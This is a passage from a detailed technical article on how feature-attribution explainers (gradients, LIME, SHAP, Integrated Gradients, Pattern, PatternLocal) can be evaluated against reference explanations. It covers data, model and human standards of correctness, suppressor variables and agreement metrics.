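# Evaluating explanations against ground truth: when a correct explanation can be defined

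## Feature attributions and reference explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence is a part of machine learning research that tries to find out why a model gave a particular output. Its most common product is the feature attribution, a list of scores meant to measure how much each part of the input mattered to one prediction. Scores for a photograph usually appear as a heatmap over the picture, while scores for a loan application might appear as a bar chart with bars for income, existing debt and so on. Dozens of methods compute such scores, but checking whether the scores are right is difficult because it requires a reference to compare them with.

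A model here is a function f that takes an input x of d numbers and returns a number, such as the probability that an applicant will default. During training, an algorithm adjusts the function's parameters until its outputs on a large set of examples are close to the examples' labels. The parameters are fixed after training, and an attribution concerns the trained function at one input. A feature is one part of the input: a pixel, a word, a time step, or a column in a table. Single pixels and time steps often mean little by themselves, so researchers also treat groups of them as one feature. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) gives image patches and windows of consecutive time steps as the usual groups. An explainer is a method that takes a model and an input and produces an attribution.

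### How the main explainers work

The simplest explainer is the gradient. It consists of the partial derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Training a neural network already requires derivatives, so the software to compute them exists, and computing the gradient takes very little computation.

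Occlusion removes a feature, runs the model again and records the drop in its output, so the score of feature j is f(x) − f(x without j). A model with twenty inputs still needs twenty numbers, so another value, called the baseline, has to replace the missing one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, lists the common choices: zeros, the population average, a draw from the training data, or something suited to the type of input, such as a blurred copy of an image.

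LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution scores. The method relies on the original model being approximately linear near the input, even if it is highly nonlinear overall.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players: let the players join one at a time, note how much each adds on arrival, and average over every possible order of arrival. SHAP treats the features as players and the model's output as the winnings. Write v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are present and the others sit at the baseline. The Shapley value of feature i is then

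φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Shapley proved that no other rule meets four conditions at once. The scores must add up to the total; interchangeable features must get equal scores; a feature that never changes anything must get zero; and the scores for the sum of two games must be the sums of the scores. The catch is cost, since d features form 2^d sets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact computation at about twenty features. Beyond that, KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of sets and works with any model, while TreeSHAP exploits the structure of decision trees to get exact values quickly.

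Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by the difference between its actual and baseline values. Like Shapley values, the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. The method needs a model with gradients, so it can't be used on decision trees.

### A worked example

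Take f = 3a + b, and the input a = 2, b = 5, so that the output is 11.

The gradient is (3, 1), so increasing a by one raises the output by three, and increasing b by one raises it by one. The gradient is the same for all values of a and b.

Contributions can also be measured from a baseline of zero. Occlusion sets a to zero, and the output falls from 11 to 5. Setting b to zero instead lowers it from 11 to 6, so the attribution is (6, 5). Shapley values are the same, because a adds 6 and b adds 5 regardless of which is added first. Integrated Gradients also gives (6, 5), because the slopes are constant and each is multiplied by the input's distance from zero, giving 3 × 2 = 6 for a and 1 × 5 = 5 for b. LIME gives (3, 1) if one fits its line to the values of a and b, and (6, 5) if one fits it to switches that turn them on and off.

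Both (3, 1) and (6, 5) describe f correctly. The first pair is the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each feature. The second is how much each feature contributes to the output of 11 compared with an input of zeros, and it would change with a different baseline. At this input, both pairs rank a first. If b were 7, the gradient would still be (3, 1) but the contributions would be (6, 7), so someone asking for "the most important feature" would get a from one explainer and b from the other, even though both explainers are correct.

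A trained network behaves the same way. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generated data in which the target was the sum of two variables, the square of a third, a yes/no variable and noise, and trained a network on 2,000 examples. One of the first two variables had a mean of 2. The gradient gave it a score close to one on every test example. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave it scores spread around 2, like the variable's own values. Koenen and Wright conclude that gradients are unsuitable as ground truth for any method that aims to divide the output among the inputs.

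### The missing answer key

Predictions are easy to grade because labels provide the correct answers. The German Credit dataset, a long-standing benchmark, describes 1,000 loan applicants by twenty features and labels each one a high or low credit risk. To grade a model, researchers hold back some of the applicants, run the model on them and count how often its predictions match the labels. A reference explanation, also called ground truth, would serve the same purpose for an explainer. It is the attribution, or the set of features, that researchers take as correct and score the explainer's output against.

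The German Credit data label each applicant as a good or bad risk but don't record which of the twenty attributes made a given applicant a bad risk. If a loan officer had recorded this, the note would explain the applicant's risk but not necessarily the model's prediction, which may have depended on other attributes. These are two different notions of ground truth. Most datasets also lack recorded reasons. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, write that a ground truth for explanations is typically unavailable in real applications of explainers.

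Inspecting every parameter of a model is not enough to determine a correct explanation. The function f = 3a + b is fully visible, yet it supports two attributions until the question is specified. Even with the question specified, nobody can read the reasons for a network's output directly from its millions of parameters.

Looking at the heatmap also reveals little about whether the explanation is correct. Suppose a model labels a photograph "bird" and the heatmap highlights the branches. The explainer may have failed, or it may have worked perfectly and the model really does depend on branches. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, points out that a person cannot tell these cases apart by eye. The opposite case is worse, because a heatmap that neatly highlights the bird will look fine even if it comes from a bad explainer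 applied to a bad model.

### Explainers disagree

This would matter less if explainers gave roughly the same scores, because one could then use any of them without settling what makes an explanation correct.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who work with explainers. Of these, 22 almost always run more than one explainer on the same prediction, and 21 had seen explainers disagree. Few minded that the raw numbers differed, since 24 regarded numbers from different explainers as not comparable. They were bothered when explainers disagreed on the top features, their order, or their signs. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial, with bankruptcy counting towards the denial in one and against it in the other.

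The same group then measured the problem using six explainers (LIME, KernelSHAP and four based on gradients) on four datasets. One of these, COMPAS, describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features each and labels them as high or low risk. For a neural network trained on it, ten of the fifteen pairs of explainers produced negative rank correlations on multiple defendants, meaning that the features one explainer ranked high tended to be those the other ranked low. On a news dataset, most pairs put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time across the top eleven positions. The texts averaged about 44 words, so two random orderings would match in roughly 2% of positions. The explainers mostly did better than chance, but not by enough to be much use to a person who wants to know which word mattered.

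Images were an exception. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when the features were whole regions of the picture, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation between two gradient-based explainers that scored single pixels was 0.001.

Koenen and Wright think most of this disagreement is harmless, like that between (3, 1) and (6, 5), and the COMPAS results fit their view rather well. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients consistently agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input. The first two methods measure sensitivity and the other two measure contribution, and methods from different groups consistently disagreed.

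This is probably not the only reason explainers disagree. *GRANITE* (2026) traces contradictions to two further sources, how an explainer handles features that act jointly and how it handles correlated ones. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, counts it as disagreement when a single explainer gives different scores after its own settings change. *XALIGN* (2026) reports that TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME do not always agree on the direction of a feature's effect, though the first two both compute Shapley values.

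*XALIGN* treats agreement across explainers as informative and disagreement as a sign that an analyst should look more closely. This is a sensible working habit, but agreement is weak evidence of correctness, since explainers can agree simply because they do nearly the same calculation, as the gradient and SmoothGrad do.

A practitioner with two conflicting feature attributions can't tell from them alone whether they concern different questions or one is wrong. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants, about half from universities and half from industry, pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. Participants picked KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7.0%. The usual reasons were that one method had the better theory or the more recent paper, that one explanation fitted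 the participant's intuition, or that LIME and SHAP are the usual methods for tabular data. Of the fourteen participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two proposed measuring how well each explanation matched the model. Fourteen people are a small sample, but a larger group would probably have done no better, because they would also have had nothing to compare the explanations to.

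### Four hundred ways to score an explanation

Measuring, as those two proposed, requires choosing a metric, and there are many. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 1,459 papers and found 362 that introduced a metric of explanation quality or a variant of one. They sorted the metrics, more than 400 in total, into 41 families. Earlier reviews had listed between 10 and 90 metrics. The journal version of the review, published in January 2026, has the same counts of sources and families.

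Two of the 41 families need a known correct rationale. In one, researchers compare the explanation with a reference that comes with the dataset, and in the other, they run the explainer on a model simple enough for a person to read. Of the remaining families, thirteen require only the explanation and the input, another thirteen also use the model's outputs or internal activations, seven alter the input and record what happens, and six alter or retrain the model.

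Comparing explanations with a dataset's reference is the most popular idea in the review, and 119 of the 362 sources propose some version of it. The second most popular, with 75 sources, is to remove the features that the explainer ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. Many of the 119 sources use references from human annotators, which DFKI, the German research centre that hosts the review's website, considers less reliable than references that follow from how researchers generated the data, so the count does not show that reliable references are plentiful.

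For the other 39 families, few metrics come with a threshold for what counts as a good explanation, and Dembinsky and colleagues did not test whether the metrics agree with one another. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report that several studies testing some of these metrics found many widely used ones to be unreliable and unstable from one experiment to the next. They attribute this largely to the missing external reference, and compare it to evaluating a clustering algorithm on unlabeled data, where one can measure how tight the clusters are but not whether they are the right clusters.

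A reference explanation would resolve much of this, provided it is correct. We therefore need to know which tasks have a correct explanation and how to identify it.

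## What an explanation can be correct about: the data, the model or human judgement

Suppose a network of hospitals trains a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and one hospital prints a watermark in the corner of every film. The classifier labels one of that hospital's films "pneumonia", and an explainer highlights the watermark. Whether the highlight is correct depends on whether it should describe the films, the classifier or the reasons a radiologist would give.

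### Three standards of correctness

Under the data standard, a correct explanation picks out the features that carry information about the target. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, write these features as a set:

F_dep = { j : Xⱼ is not independent of Y }

Here Xⱼ is feature j and Y is the target. Two variables are independent when knowing the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. The watermark belongs to F_dep if pneumonia is more common or less common among films that have it than among those that don't. The definition doesn't involve a model, so the set is the same for every classifier trained on these films.

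Under the model standard, a correct explanation picks out the features that change the model's output. For a linear model, these are the features with non-zero coefficients. Wilming and colleagues don't attempt a general definition for more complex models. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure how much the output drops when part of the input is removed, as occlusion does. They use artificial inputs from which they can remove parts cleanly. The watermark meets this standard if erasing it changes the classifier's output, regardless of which hospital treats more pneumonia patients. Researchers usually mean accuracy by this standard when they refer to faithfulness.

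Under the human standard, a correct explanation picks out the features a person would point to. This agreement with human judgement is called plausibility. For example, a radiologist would outline the cloudy part of the lung and ignore the watermark.

The standards come apart once we fill in the details of the case:

| Situation | Does the watermark carry information about the label? | Does erasing it change the output? | Would a radiologist mark it? |
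|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital with the watermark has more pneumonia patients, and the classifier exploits this | yes | yes | no |
| The films are the same, but the classifier depends only on the lungs | yes | no | no |
| All hospitals have the same share of pneumonia patients, but the one with the watermark has a machine that makes brighter films, and the classifier uses the watermark to correct for this | no | yes | no |

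When the classifier depends only on the lungs, an explainer that highlights the watermark is right by the data standard and wrong by the model standard. In the case of the brighter films, the highlight is wrong by the data standard and right by the model standard. Judged against radiologists' outlines, the highlight would always be an error, even when the classifier depends entirely on the watermark.

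### Suppressor variables

The watermark that helps correct for brightness is a suppressor variable: a feature that carries no information about the target alone but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an example with two features. Let X2 be independent of the target Y, and let

X1 = Y − X2

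Adding X2 to both sides gives Y = X1 + X2, so the best linear model is f = X1 + X2, which always predicts Y correctly. If Y = 1 and X2 = 4, then X1 = −3 and the model outputs −3 + 4 = 1. Measured from a baseline of zero, the contributions are −3 for X1 and 4 for X2. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with this baseline all return these numbers, so they all give the larger contribution to X2, which carries no information about Y.

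The 4 is large because X1 is badly contaminated. Its value of −3 is the sum of a signal of 1 and a contamination of −4, and the model adds 4 to cancel the contamination. In the data, the model's output doesn't vary with X2, because when X2 is higher by one, X1 is lower by one and the sum still equals Y. The output changes only if someone alters X2 and holds X1 fixed, as occlusion does, and this produces a combination of values that doesn't belong to this case.

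X2 is still very useful to the model. Suppose Y has variance 1 and X2 has variance 16. A linear model given only X1 accounts for at most 1/17 of the variance in Y, or about 6%. A model given only X2 accounts for none, and a model given both accounts for all of it.

Suppressors can plausibly arise in medicine. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model can do better by adjusting each reading for the patient's age, which gives age a non-zero weight. Wilming and colleagues describe a marker whose normal level differs between the sexes although the disease is equally common in both. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis might wrongly conclude that one sex is at greater risk. In photographs, lighting and weather could play the same role. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that it is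 hard to estimate how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. The frequency probably varies a lot between fields.

Even a model as simple as f = X1 + X2 doesn't contain the information needed to tell whether X2 is informative about Y. If X1 and X2 were independent in a second dataset and Y were their sum, the best model would again be f = X1 + X2, but X2 would now carry information about Y. An explainer that uses only f and the input (−3, 4) must return the same scores for both datasets. If it marks X2 as important, it is wrong about the first dataset by the data standard, and if it doesn't, it misses an informative feature in the second.

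### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues turn the data standard into a requirement for explainers, which they call the statistical association property. An explainer has the property if every feature it marks as important is statistically associated with the target:

"eⱼ indicates importance" ⇒ Xⱼ is not independent of Y

where eⱼ is the score of feature j. The implication runs in one direction only. An explainer may leave out informative features, since a model needn't use all of them, and an explainer that never marked anything would have the property trivially. Haufe and colleagues therefore call it necessary but not sufficient. It also doesn't exclude shortcuts. If pneumonia is more common in the hospital with the watermark, the watermark is associated with the label and the explainer may mark it.

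Their case for the requirement is that people use explanations for three purposes, and that each purpose fails without it.

One purpose of explanations is to check models and data. A radiologist may reject a cancer detector because it highlighted harmless tissue, although the detector may have used that tissue only to correct its reading of another area. If a hiring model puts weight on sex, a regulator cannot tell from this whether the model exploits a link between sex and job performance, removes an irrelevant effect of sex from another feature, or even removes the influence of sex from its output.

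Researchers also hope to use explainers for scientific discovery, for example to find genes that contribute to a disease through interactions too complex for classical statistics. If an explainer also highlights suppressors, a highlighted gene may have no connection with the disease.

People also use explanations to decide what to change. If a bank's model turns down an applicant, an explainer might report which changes to the application would reverse the decision. Changing a suppressor can do this without making the applicant any more likely to repay. In the two-feature example, changing X1 or X2 does not affect Y, because Y helps produce X1, not the other way round. Having the property would not be enough here, as Haufe and colleagues recognise. A symptom is associated with its disease, but treating the symptom may leave the disease as it was.

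Most popular explainers lack the property. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, proved this for many of them on a small classification problem. The class is Y = ±1, feature x1 is Y plus noise, and feature x2 is noise alone. The two noises have standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c. The best linear classifier gives the features weights in the ratio

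w2 / w1 = −c · s1 / s2

so x2 gets a non-zero weight whenever the noises are correlated. With c = 0.8 and s1 three times s2, the weight on the uninformative feature is 2.4 times the weight on the informative one. Taking only the top-ranked features would therefore not remove the suppressor.

Together with earlier results by other researchers, these derivations give Haufe and colleagues a list of methods that attribute importance to suppressors:

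- the gradient, LIME and Integrated Gradients;
- Shapley values and SHAP, though the result for Shapley values can depend on how one defines the value of a set of features;
- permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy;
- partial dependence plots, which show the model's average output at each value of a feature;
- counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the input that reverses the decision;
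- layer-wise relevance propagation and Deep Taylor decomposition, which pass the output back through a network's layers and divide it among the inputs;
- pixel flipping, a deletion test that researchers normally use to judge explainers.

Pixel flipping is on the list because removing a suppressor makes predictions worse, so an explainer that marked X2 would score well on this kind of test.

The version of SHAP that takes correlations between features into account still gives the uninformative feature in the example the larger share. This version averages the model's output over the values that missing features tend to have given the features that are present, instead of setting the missing features to a baseline. If Y and X2 are normally distributed around zero with variances 1 and 16, the expected output is −3/17, or about −0.18, given only X1 = −3. It is 0 given only X2, and 1 given both.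 X2 adds nothing if it is added first and 1.18 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.59. X1 gets the remaining 0.41. X2 gets more because it becomes informative once X1 is known, and Shapley values include that contribution.

Several methods give the suppressor a score of exactly zero in the classification problem that Wilming and colleagues analysed. The simplest, Pattern, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output across the data. In the two-feature example, the output equals Y, so the score of X2 is Cov(X2, Y) = 0, and the score of X1 is Cov(Y − X2, Y), which is the variance of Y. Two others, M-plots and the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM), average the output over the cases that share a given value of the feature. All three let the other features vary as they do in the data, whereas occlusion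 holds them fixed.

### Testing explainers against the data standard

Wilming and colleagues also ran simulations to see how much this matters with more features. Each image has 8 × 8 pixels and is the sum of three components. The signal, whose sign depends on the class, occupies a blob in the upper left corner and another in the lower left. A distractor, whose strength is random and unrelated to the class, occupies the upper left and upper right. Noise correlated between pixels covers the whole image. The upper right corner is the suppressor because a classifier can estimate the distractor's strength there and subtract it from the upper left, where it obscures the signal.

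For each of five signal strengths, the researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each. The reference explanation was the set of pixels in the two signal blobs. One of their agreement scores was the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel ranks above a randomly chosen other pixel, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

At the strongest signal the classifiers were almost always right, but LIME and permutation importance stayed at an agreement score of about 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well. Pattern, FIRM and two extensions of Pattern to neural networks, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, came close to 1. Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation gave the lower left corner, which has signal and no distractor, much less importance than the upper right, which has distractor and no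 signal. When Wilming and colleagues removed the lower left blob, which made the classifiers rely more on the suppressor, the explainers highlighted the suppressor more.

These results show that common explainers can fail badly by the data standard even when the classifier is excellent. They don't show that LIME misdescribed the classifier, because the classifier did put weight on the upper right corner. Pattern's near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because in this linear setting a pixel belongs to the reference set exactly when its covariance with the class is non-zero, and Pattern computes nearly that covariance. PatternNet and PatternAttribution produced maps for single images that closely matched their maps for the whole dataset and barely resembled the images they were meant to explain.

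### Reducing false positives in non-linear models

Pattern gives one set of scores for a whole linear model. A non-linear model may depend on different features at different inputs, so Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, developed a local version called PatternLocal. It first runs an explainer such as LIME to get a linear approximation of the model near the input, with weights w. It then takes training examples, giving more weight to those near the input, and computes the approximation's output ỹ for each. The score of feature j is

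aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

where λ is a constant that keeps the estimate stable. Gjølbye and colleagues deliberately use ỹ and not the true label, since scores based on the label would explain the task and not the model. PatternLocal thus tries to satisfy the data and model standards together.

One example has three features, x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, where s1, s2 and d are independent random numbers centred on zero. The label is +1 if s1 and s2 have the same sign and −1 otherwise. The best classifier uses x3 to remove d from the other two features, which makes x3 a suppressor. LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient all gave x3 substantial scores, while PatternLocal gave it a score close to zero. But the proof that x3's PatternLocal score is zero uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood the features would be almost uncorrelated and the scores would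 move back towards w, so PatternLocal needs a neighbourhood wide enough to contain the correlation it uses.

The same example shows a problem with the statistical association property. Knowing x1 alone doesn't help predict the label, because s2 is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the same is true of x2. Under the property as Haufe and colleagues define it, an explainer must not mark any of the three features, although together they determine the label. PatternLocal marks x1 and x2, which is surely the better answer, but this violates the property.

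Extending the definition to include features that become informative once others are known would admit x1 and x2, but it would also admit every suppressor, since X2 in the earlier example becomes informative once X1 is known. To separate the two kinds of feature, we have to know how the data were generated, that is, that s1 and s2 determine the label and d only interferes. Wilming and colleagues note that a definition based on the equations that generate the data would be more fundamental, but that these equations are hard to find in practice. They also accept that non-linear problems may not always have a clear division between informative and uninformative features.

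Gjølbye and colleagues then tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of 64 × 64 images in which small, Tetris-like shapes of four blocks appear against noise. The shapes are the reference explanation. When the noise is smoothed, background pixels near a shape can be used to remove noise from the shape, so those pixels become suppressors. The test included only classifiers with at least 90% accuracy. PatternLocal did better than the other methods when the class depended on the combination of two shapes' signs, and in most tests where the shapes could move and rotate. When the shapes could move and rotate against smoothed noise, it still beat the other explainers but did no better than two edge detectors, and sometimes did worse.

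An edge detector is a filter that finds sharp changes in brightness. It takes only the image as input, so it would return the same heatmap for a perfect classifier and for one that guessed at random. Yet it can compete with the best explainers, so we may learn little about a particular model from a high score by the data standard. The edge detector's success did depend on the sharp outlines of the shapes. Artificial lesions in brain scans have less clear edges, and the edge detectors failed on them in the examples Gjølbye and colleagues show. PatternLocal matched the lesions better than LIME did.

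PatternLocal needs representative training data near each input, and the inputs must be roughly aligned with one another. That is reasonable for medical scans taken from standard angles but not for ordinary photographs. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings by comparing its output with the reference explanations on separate validation images. This made the comparison fair, but someone with a real task and no reference explanations can't tune this way and may get worse results.

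### The case for describing the model

Haufe co-wrote all four papers that develop the case against suppressors, and not everyone accepts the standard those papers use. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish ground truth about the process that generated the data from ground truth about the model, and choose the model. They think a faithful explanation should report the features that influenced the prediction, even if the model relies on undesirable correlations.

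If this is the aim, the score of 4 for X2 correctly describes f = X1 + X2 at that input, so it is not a false positive. It is also useful. If the sensor that measures X2 breaks and reads zero, the model outputs −3 when the right answer is 1. If an engineer instead repairs the sensor for X1 so that it no longer picks up contamination, X1 becomes 1 and the model outputs 1 + 4 = 5. Both errors have size 4, which is the contribution of X2. An engineer who had seen only the Pattern scores would have had no reason to worry about X2.

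The model standard is also the right one for finding features that a model should not have learned to use. In the simulations with no signal, the linear classifiers reached 60% accuracy on the training images and 50% on new ones, so they had learned accidental patterns in the noise. Because no pixel had a real association with the class, an explainer with the statistical association property would have had to leave the whole image blank, which would have hidden the defect from someone debugging the classifier.

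Wilming and colleagues grant that a feature's influence on the output may be useful for debugging. Haufe and colleagues likewise say that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs mainly needs to know which ones the model uses. They still object that readers can't tell from a score why the model uses a feature, and that people usually read "important" as "related to the target". I think they are right about how people read scores, but that is a reason to label the scores properly, not proof that the scores are wrong. Their claim that the property is necessary for checking models goes too far, since some checks are only about what the model does.

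The choice between the data and model standards therefore depends on the purpose. Predicting how a model will fail, removing inputs it doesn't need and finding out how to change its decision call for the model standard. Learning which symptoms or genes go with a disease calls for the data standard. Checking for discrimination or shortcuts calls for both. A hiring model that uses sex may be exploiting an association between sex and the target or, if there is no association, removing irrelevant variation. Deciding what to change in the world requires causal knowledge that neither standard supplies.

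### Human annotations as a reference

Most datasets come without a reference, so researchers often get one from people. DFKI describes two ways to do this. Annotators can mark the features they consider relevant, such as the words that make a film review negative, or researchers can reuse annotations made for another purpose, such as a box around the bird in a photograph or an expert's outline of a tumour in a scan.

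Such a reference records what people regard as the reason for the label, so a high agreement score is evidence of plausibility. It is evidence of faithfulness only if we assume that an accurate model bases its predictions on the features people marked, which DFKI identifies as the central assumption behind such comparisons. This assumption can fail for the X-ray classifier, which can be accurate without using the lungs if the watermark is a good guide to pneumonia. An explainer that highlights the lungs would then score higher than one that correctly highlights the watermark. Some researchers recommend restricting the test to correct and confident predictions, but this doesn't help, because the watermark can make the classifier both correct and confident.

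Annotators can also be wrong about the data. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may use a real pattern that no expert knows about, so an expert would reject a correct explanation. Experts can accept wrong explanations too. In their theoretical paper, Wilming and colleagues give the example of a pathologist who looks for familiar structures in a heatmap and ignores the rest, so the heatmap reinforces what the pathologist already believed.

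Human judgement is still the right reference when the question is about the reader. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, studied how explanations affect clinicians who read chest X-rays with a model's help. Three radiologists rated how clinically correct the information in each explanation was, on a scale from 1 to 7. Kayser and colleagues distinguish this rating from faithfulness and from plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is. An expert's judgement fits here because a clinician acts on what the explanation reports about the patient, regardless of how the model reached its output.

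The participants were 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays: 20 with only the model's suggestion, 20 with the suggestion and a heatmap, 20 with the suggestion and a written explanation, and 20 with all three. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right 70% of the time. Written explanations alone led people to rely on the model too much, and the combination of text and heatmap was the most useful.

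Clinically correct explanations helped when the model's suggestion was right, but misled participants into agreeing with it when it was wrong. In one case the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and explanations that the radiologists had rated highly made participants more likely to accept this. In another it wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and poorly rated explanations helped participants notice the error. So even where experts provide the right reference, an explanation with a higher score isn't always more helpful.

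Human annotations are also a legitimate way to test the model. If there is independent evidence that an explainer is faithful, a mismatch between its output and a radiologist's outline suggests that the classifier depends on something other than the visible disease. The outline is then a reference for what the classifier should use. Without such evidence, the mismatch could come from the explainer, the classifier or the radiologist, and the agreement score alone doesn't show which.

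## How agreement with a reference is scored

Most reference explanations give the set of features that belong to the correct explanation, while an attribution gives each feature a number. Researchers can compare these numbers with the set in several ways, which can produce quite different agreement scores for the same attribution.

Suppose a signal has ten time steps, with an event at steps 4 to 6, and an explainer returns these attributions:

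| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

In what follows, aⱼ is the attribution of step j, G is the reference set {4, 5, 6}, |G| is its size, and d is the number of features, here ten. The chance level of a score is its average over random shuffles of the ten attributions.

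### The main scores

The pointing game tests whether the feature with the highest attribution lies inside the reference. Step 4 has the highest attribution, so this is a hit. Over a whole dataset the score is

hits / (hits + misses)

which runs from 0 to 1, with a chance level of |G|/d, or 0.30. Jianming Zhang and colleagues introduced the game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) to test how well heatmaps locate objects in crowded scenes. It needs very little processing of the heatmap and doesn't require the heatmap to cover the whole object. The drawback is that a heatmap with one correct pixel and a thousand wrong ones still scores a hit if the correct pixel is the brightest.

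Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek proposed two finer scores in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020). Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the reference:

Σ_{j in G} aⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ

In the example, mass accuracy is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.55, since the attributions add up to 1. Relevance rank accuracy is the fraction of the |G| features with the highest attributions that lie in the reference. The top three steps are 4, 5 and 7, so the score is 2/3. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and have a chance level of 0.30. Rank accuracy depends only on the order of the attributions, so if the attribution of step 4 were 3.00 instead of 0.30, it would stay at 2/3, while mass accuracy would rise to 0.88. Image researchers also use mass accuracy and call it the "energy-based pointing game".

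Intersection over union compares two sets, so it requires a set S of features that the explanation selects:

|S ∩ G| / |S ∪ G|

This ratio measures how closely the selected region matches the reference, and both missing and extra features lower it. The botanist Paul Jaccard devised it in the early twentieth century to compare the plants of different districts, and it is now the usual way to grade object detectors. If S is the top three steps, two steps are in both sets and four are in at least one, so the score is 0.5. The range is again 0 to 1, but the chance level depends on the size of S and is about 0.20 here. When S has as many members as G, the score equals r / (2 − r), where r is the rank accuracy, so for a single signal it gives no information beyond rank accuracy.

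The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is the probability that a random reference feature ranks above a random other feature, with ties counting half. It does not require a selected set, and Wilming and colleagues used it to score explanations on their simulated images. In the example, three reference steps and seven other steps make 21 pairs. Step 4 ranks above all seven other steps, for 7 points. Step 5 ranks above six and ties with step 7, for 6.5. Step 6 ranks above step 10, ties with five steps and ranks below step 7, for 3.5. The total is 17, so the area is 17/21, or about 0.81. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, whatever the size of the reference.

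This score can be high even when the top of the ranking contains nothing from the reference. Suppose a signal has 1,000 steps, ten of which form the event, and forty other steps rank above all ten. Each event step still beats 950 of the 990 others, so the area is 0.96, while rank accuracy is zero. The area under the precision-recall curve is more sensitive to errors at the top of the ranking, and its chance level is roughly |G|/d. Precision is the share of selected features that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the selection covers. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) describes a Python package that computes both areas for time series and can adjust them for the size of the reference.

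Unlike these scores, the Hausdorff distance takes into account how far a wrong feature is from the event. It is the largest distance from any member of S or G to the nearest member of the other set. In the example it is 1, because step 7 is one step from the event and step 6 is one step from the selection. A perfect match gives 0, there is no fixed upper limit, and a random choice of three steps averages about 2.9. If the attributions of steps 7 and 10 were swapped, the distance would rise from 1 to 4 and every other score would stay the same. However, because only the largest distance counts, a single stray feature can determine the result.

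Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, consider the pointing game too coarse for tasks in which a model labels every time step. They keep the steps whose attribution exceeds a chosen fraction of the maximum and compare the model's labels at those steps with the true event. Their score is

α × existence + (1 − α) × overlap

where existence is 1 if any kept step correctly falls within the event, overlap measures how much of the event the kept steps cover, and α sets the balance. If α is 0.5 and the model labels steps 4 and 5 correctly, the example scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83. The overlap can give more weight to the beginning of the event, which is useful if early detection matters. Step 7 doesn't lower the score, so anyone who wants to penalise highlights outside the event has to score those separately.

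### References with magnitudes

Some references give an amount for each feature. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues need scores for such references because they measure how much each part of an input changes the model's output. They borrowed two from research on where people look in a picture. Both treat the attribution and the reference as distributions, meaning non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Let gⱼ be the reference amount for feature j. The similarity score is the amount the two distributions share:

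Σⱼ min(aⱼ, gⱼ)

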